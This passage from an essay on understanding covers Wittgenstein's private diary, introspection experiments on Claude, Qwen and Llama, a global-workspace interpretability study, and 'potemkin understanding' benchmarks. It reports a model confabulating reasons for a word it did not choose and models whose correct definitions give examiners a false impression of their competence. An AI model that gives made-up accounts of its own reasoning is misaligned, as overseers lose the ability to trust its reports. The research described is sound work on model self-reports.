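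Much of the dispute goes away once we specify what the chemist understands. Her internal understanding is excellent, and doesn't require phlogiston to exist. Her understanding of burning is a matter of degree, and Elgin seems right that she has some. But neither philosopher would credit someone with understanding the world merely because her beliefs fit together and she feels that she understands.

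The example also isn't a case of understanding without grounding, because the chemist has seen candles go out and has weighed metals. Although "phlogiston" refers to nothing, many of the words she uses with it refer to real things. Philip Kitcher has argued that even "dephlogisticated air", the phlogiston theorists' name for air without phlogiston, sometimes referred to oxygen, because Joseph Priestley used it for a gas he had made and breathed.

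### Where whatever seems right is right

The chemist could be wrong about burning because her beliefs were about burning. A thinker whose words were connected only with one another might have nothing to be wrong about in this way. In section 258 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein sharpens this worry by imagining a diary in which he writes "S" on every day that he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words that other people use, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. But nothing distinguishes using "S" correctly from seeming to use it correctly. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", he writes, and so we can't talk about "right" here.

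If "S" had a settled meaning, the writer could make the ordinary mistake of remembering it wrongly. Wittgenstein's worry, though, is that the writer never gave "S" a meaning that he could remember or forget. Similarly, if a closed system's only standard for understanding "zebra" were its own impression that it understood, it could be neither right nor wrong about whether it did.

One reply is that a closed system can be judged by standards other than its own satisfaction. It contradicts itself if it accepts that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cleo and Cleo is taller than Ana. A system that receives input can also be wrong when it predicts what will come next. Wittgenstein considers something similar in section 270. If he finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", he can use the diary to predict the reading on an instrument, which gives the sign a real use.

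Wittgenstein could object that the three sentences contradict each other only if "taller than" means the same thing in all of them, and ask what makes it the same. The reply needs to appeal to how the system generally uses the phrase, not to what the phrase seems to mean at the moment. If a system usually rejects such triples, it makes a mistake by its own standards when it accepts one. This is enough to distinguish seeming right from being right, at least for systems that use words fairly consistently.

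But these errors don't have to be errors about the world. A contradiction shows only that a system's claims don't fit together, and a prediction can fail because the input is wrong. Suppose a text-only model in training gives a high probability to "Canberra" after the words "The capital of Australia is", but the writer put "Sydney". Training treats the prediction as a mistake, even though Canberra is the capital. If most writers made the same error, the model would improve its predictions by learning it.

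A text-only model is still in a much better position than the diarist, because it has to use "zebra" the way many other people do. Wittgenstein thought that a shared practice like this could give a word a standard of correctness. Chalmers's pure thinker has no such practice and can rely only on its own consistency and any patterns it can predict in its thoughts.

### Can a language model report its own states?

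A language model's bare statement that it understands, like the one ChatGPT gave, is weak evidence that it does. A report would be better evidence if researchers could show that it depended on the state it described. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests for this in experiments first published in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He requires a report to be accurate and to change if the internal state changes. The model also must not have inferred its state from its own earlier output, and the report should come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to produce a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

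To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's internal activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its processing, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

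Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when he added the vector at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models released to the public claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

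Another of Lindsey's experiments produced something closer to a false impression. He asked the model for a word that came to mind while it read a sentence, but filled in its answer himself, for example with "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into its processing of the earlier sentence, it more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. So the model's report depended partly on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make the report false by changing that state.

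Later researchers disagree about how much such reports show. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the detection experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. The models often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept, disproportionately "apple". In 16.3% of its coherent answers at one setting, an injection also made Qwen say "yes" to an absurd question about Trump injecting a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains some of the reports but probably not all.

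*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a stronger criticism. It compares injections with changes to the prompt text, which don't intervene on the model's activations, and finds no evidence that the reports track interventions on hidden states in particular. A model might detect that something is odd without distinguishing an odd internal state from an odd input.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), on training small models to detect injections, defends a more favourable interpretation. As a control, its researchers asked a Llama model whether it believed that 1+1=3. The model's average preference for "yes" over "no" was close to zero, which they took to rule out a general bias towards "yes". But across settings, this preference correlated at 0.999 with the model's preference for "yes" when asked about injections. The injection may have moved both preferences up and down together, which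 would suggest a shared bias.

None of these reports is about understanding, but Lindsey mentions earlier work on something closer to it, a mechanism that responds to whether a model has information about a given person or thing. This mechanism appears to operate separately from those that retrieve the facts. People have a comparable "feeling of knowing", and *The Flatland Fallacy* cites evidence that it can be strong even when they can't recall the information. The model's mechanism could in principle be wrong in the same way. It would then serve part of the function of a sense of understanding, but nobody has shown that the model feels anything when the mechanism is active.

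### What a model reports and what it can do

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers including Lindsey published evidence that a model's ability to report on a text may be separate from its ability to handle it. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), starts from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use.

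To look for something similar in Claude, they measured how a small change at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, immediately or later. They averaged the derivatives ∂h_final/∂h over a thousand prompts, where h is the model's state at that layer and h_final is its state at the last layer. This gave them a direction for each word, corresponding to a general readiness to produce it. They call the states built from a few of these directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

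The part of a concept inside the J-space matters far more for the model's reports than its small share of the concept suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. When they swapped only the part inside the J-space, the new choice was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

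They then showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could still detect a French sentence they inserted into the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

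The model therefore reported the wrong language while handling the right one competently. This separates report from skill much more precisely than Rozenblit and Keil could in people, because the researchers changed the basis of the report and left the skill intact. However, the representations in the J-space that shape the model's reports also shape some of its reasoning. When the model had to work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing its representation of "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Changing these representations can therefore damage the model's internal understanding as well as its reports.

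The outside researchers Anthropic invited to respond to the paper differ about how much it establishes (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, find the parallels striking, but distinguish making information widely available from monitoring oneself. They wanted tests of whether the J-space represents confidence, errors, and the limits of what the model knows. Gurnee and colleagues later reported that "damn" appeared in the J-space after the model was told to suppress a thought and failed. This may be a sign of self-monitoring, but it falls well short of an accurate sense of what the model understands.

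Patrick Butlin and three other philosophers and researchers in the same collection accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They aren't yet convinced that these form a single workspace, since separate mechanisms might make different representations available. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, reproduced the core findings on a Qwen model, so they don't seem to be specific to Claude. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences, which it would need to have an impression of understanding in Strawson's sense.

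### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model can also give *us* a false impression that it understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) note in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that examiners ask only a few questions about each concept. This works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku correctly, for example, can usually recognise one. If a model can answer the same questions without having the concept, its success on the exam is misleading. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

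Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong in about 27% of cases. The reported failure rate for that task was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

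In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. To measure how common such conflicts were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and then classify their own answers in a separate conversation. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.22.

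These are failures of internal understanding. A model that defines a concept correctly and then rejects its own correct example has failed to connect its concepts, whatever they refer to. The failures occurred even in game theory, where a player's best strategy has no appearance or sound. A believer in grounding could blame a lack of hearing for GPT-4o's bad rhymes, but not for all the failures.

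The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues describe failures that they think no human who understood the concept would make, but in their main results they don't compare the models' scores with people's scores on the same test. Teachers know that students can recite a definition and then misapply it. In a further analysis, the researchers required models to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, but this improved their later performance only modestly. That makes the result harder to dismiss as recitation, though it still doesn't show how people would have done.

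The models are also old, and the large difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini suggests that inconsistency isn't a fixed feature of language models. The 2025 rates shouldn't be applied to current systems without repeating the tests.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants could presumably use a zip but couldn't explain how it worked, whereas the models in Mancoridis and colleagues' potemkin experiments could explain a concept but often couldn't use it. In both cases, success at one task made a different ability look stronger than it was. But only Rozenblit and Keil asked their subjects to rate their own understanding. The potemkin results therefore show that a model's good definitions can mislead an examiner, but not whether anything in the model corresponds to a mistaken sense of understanding.
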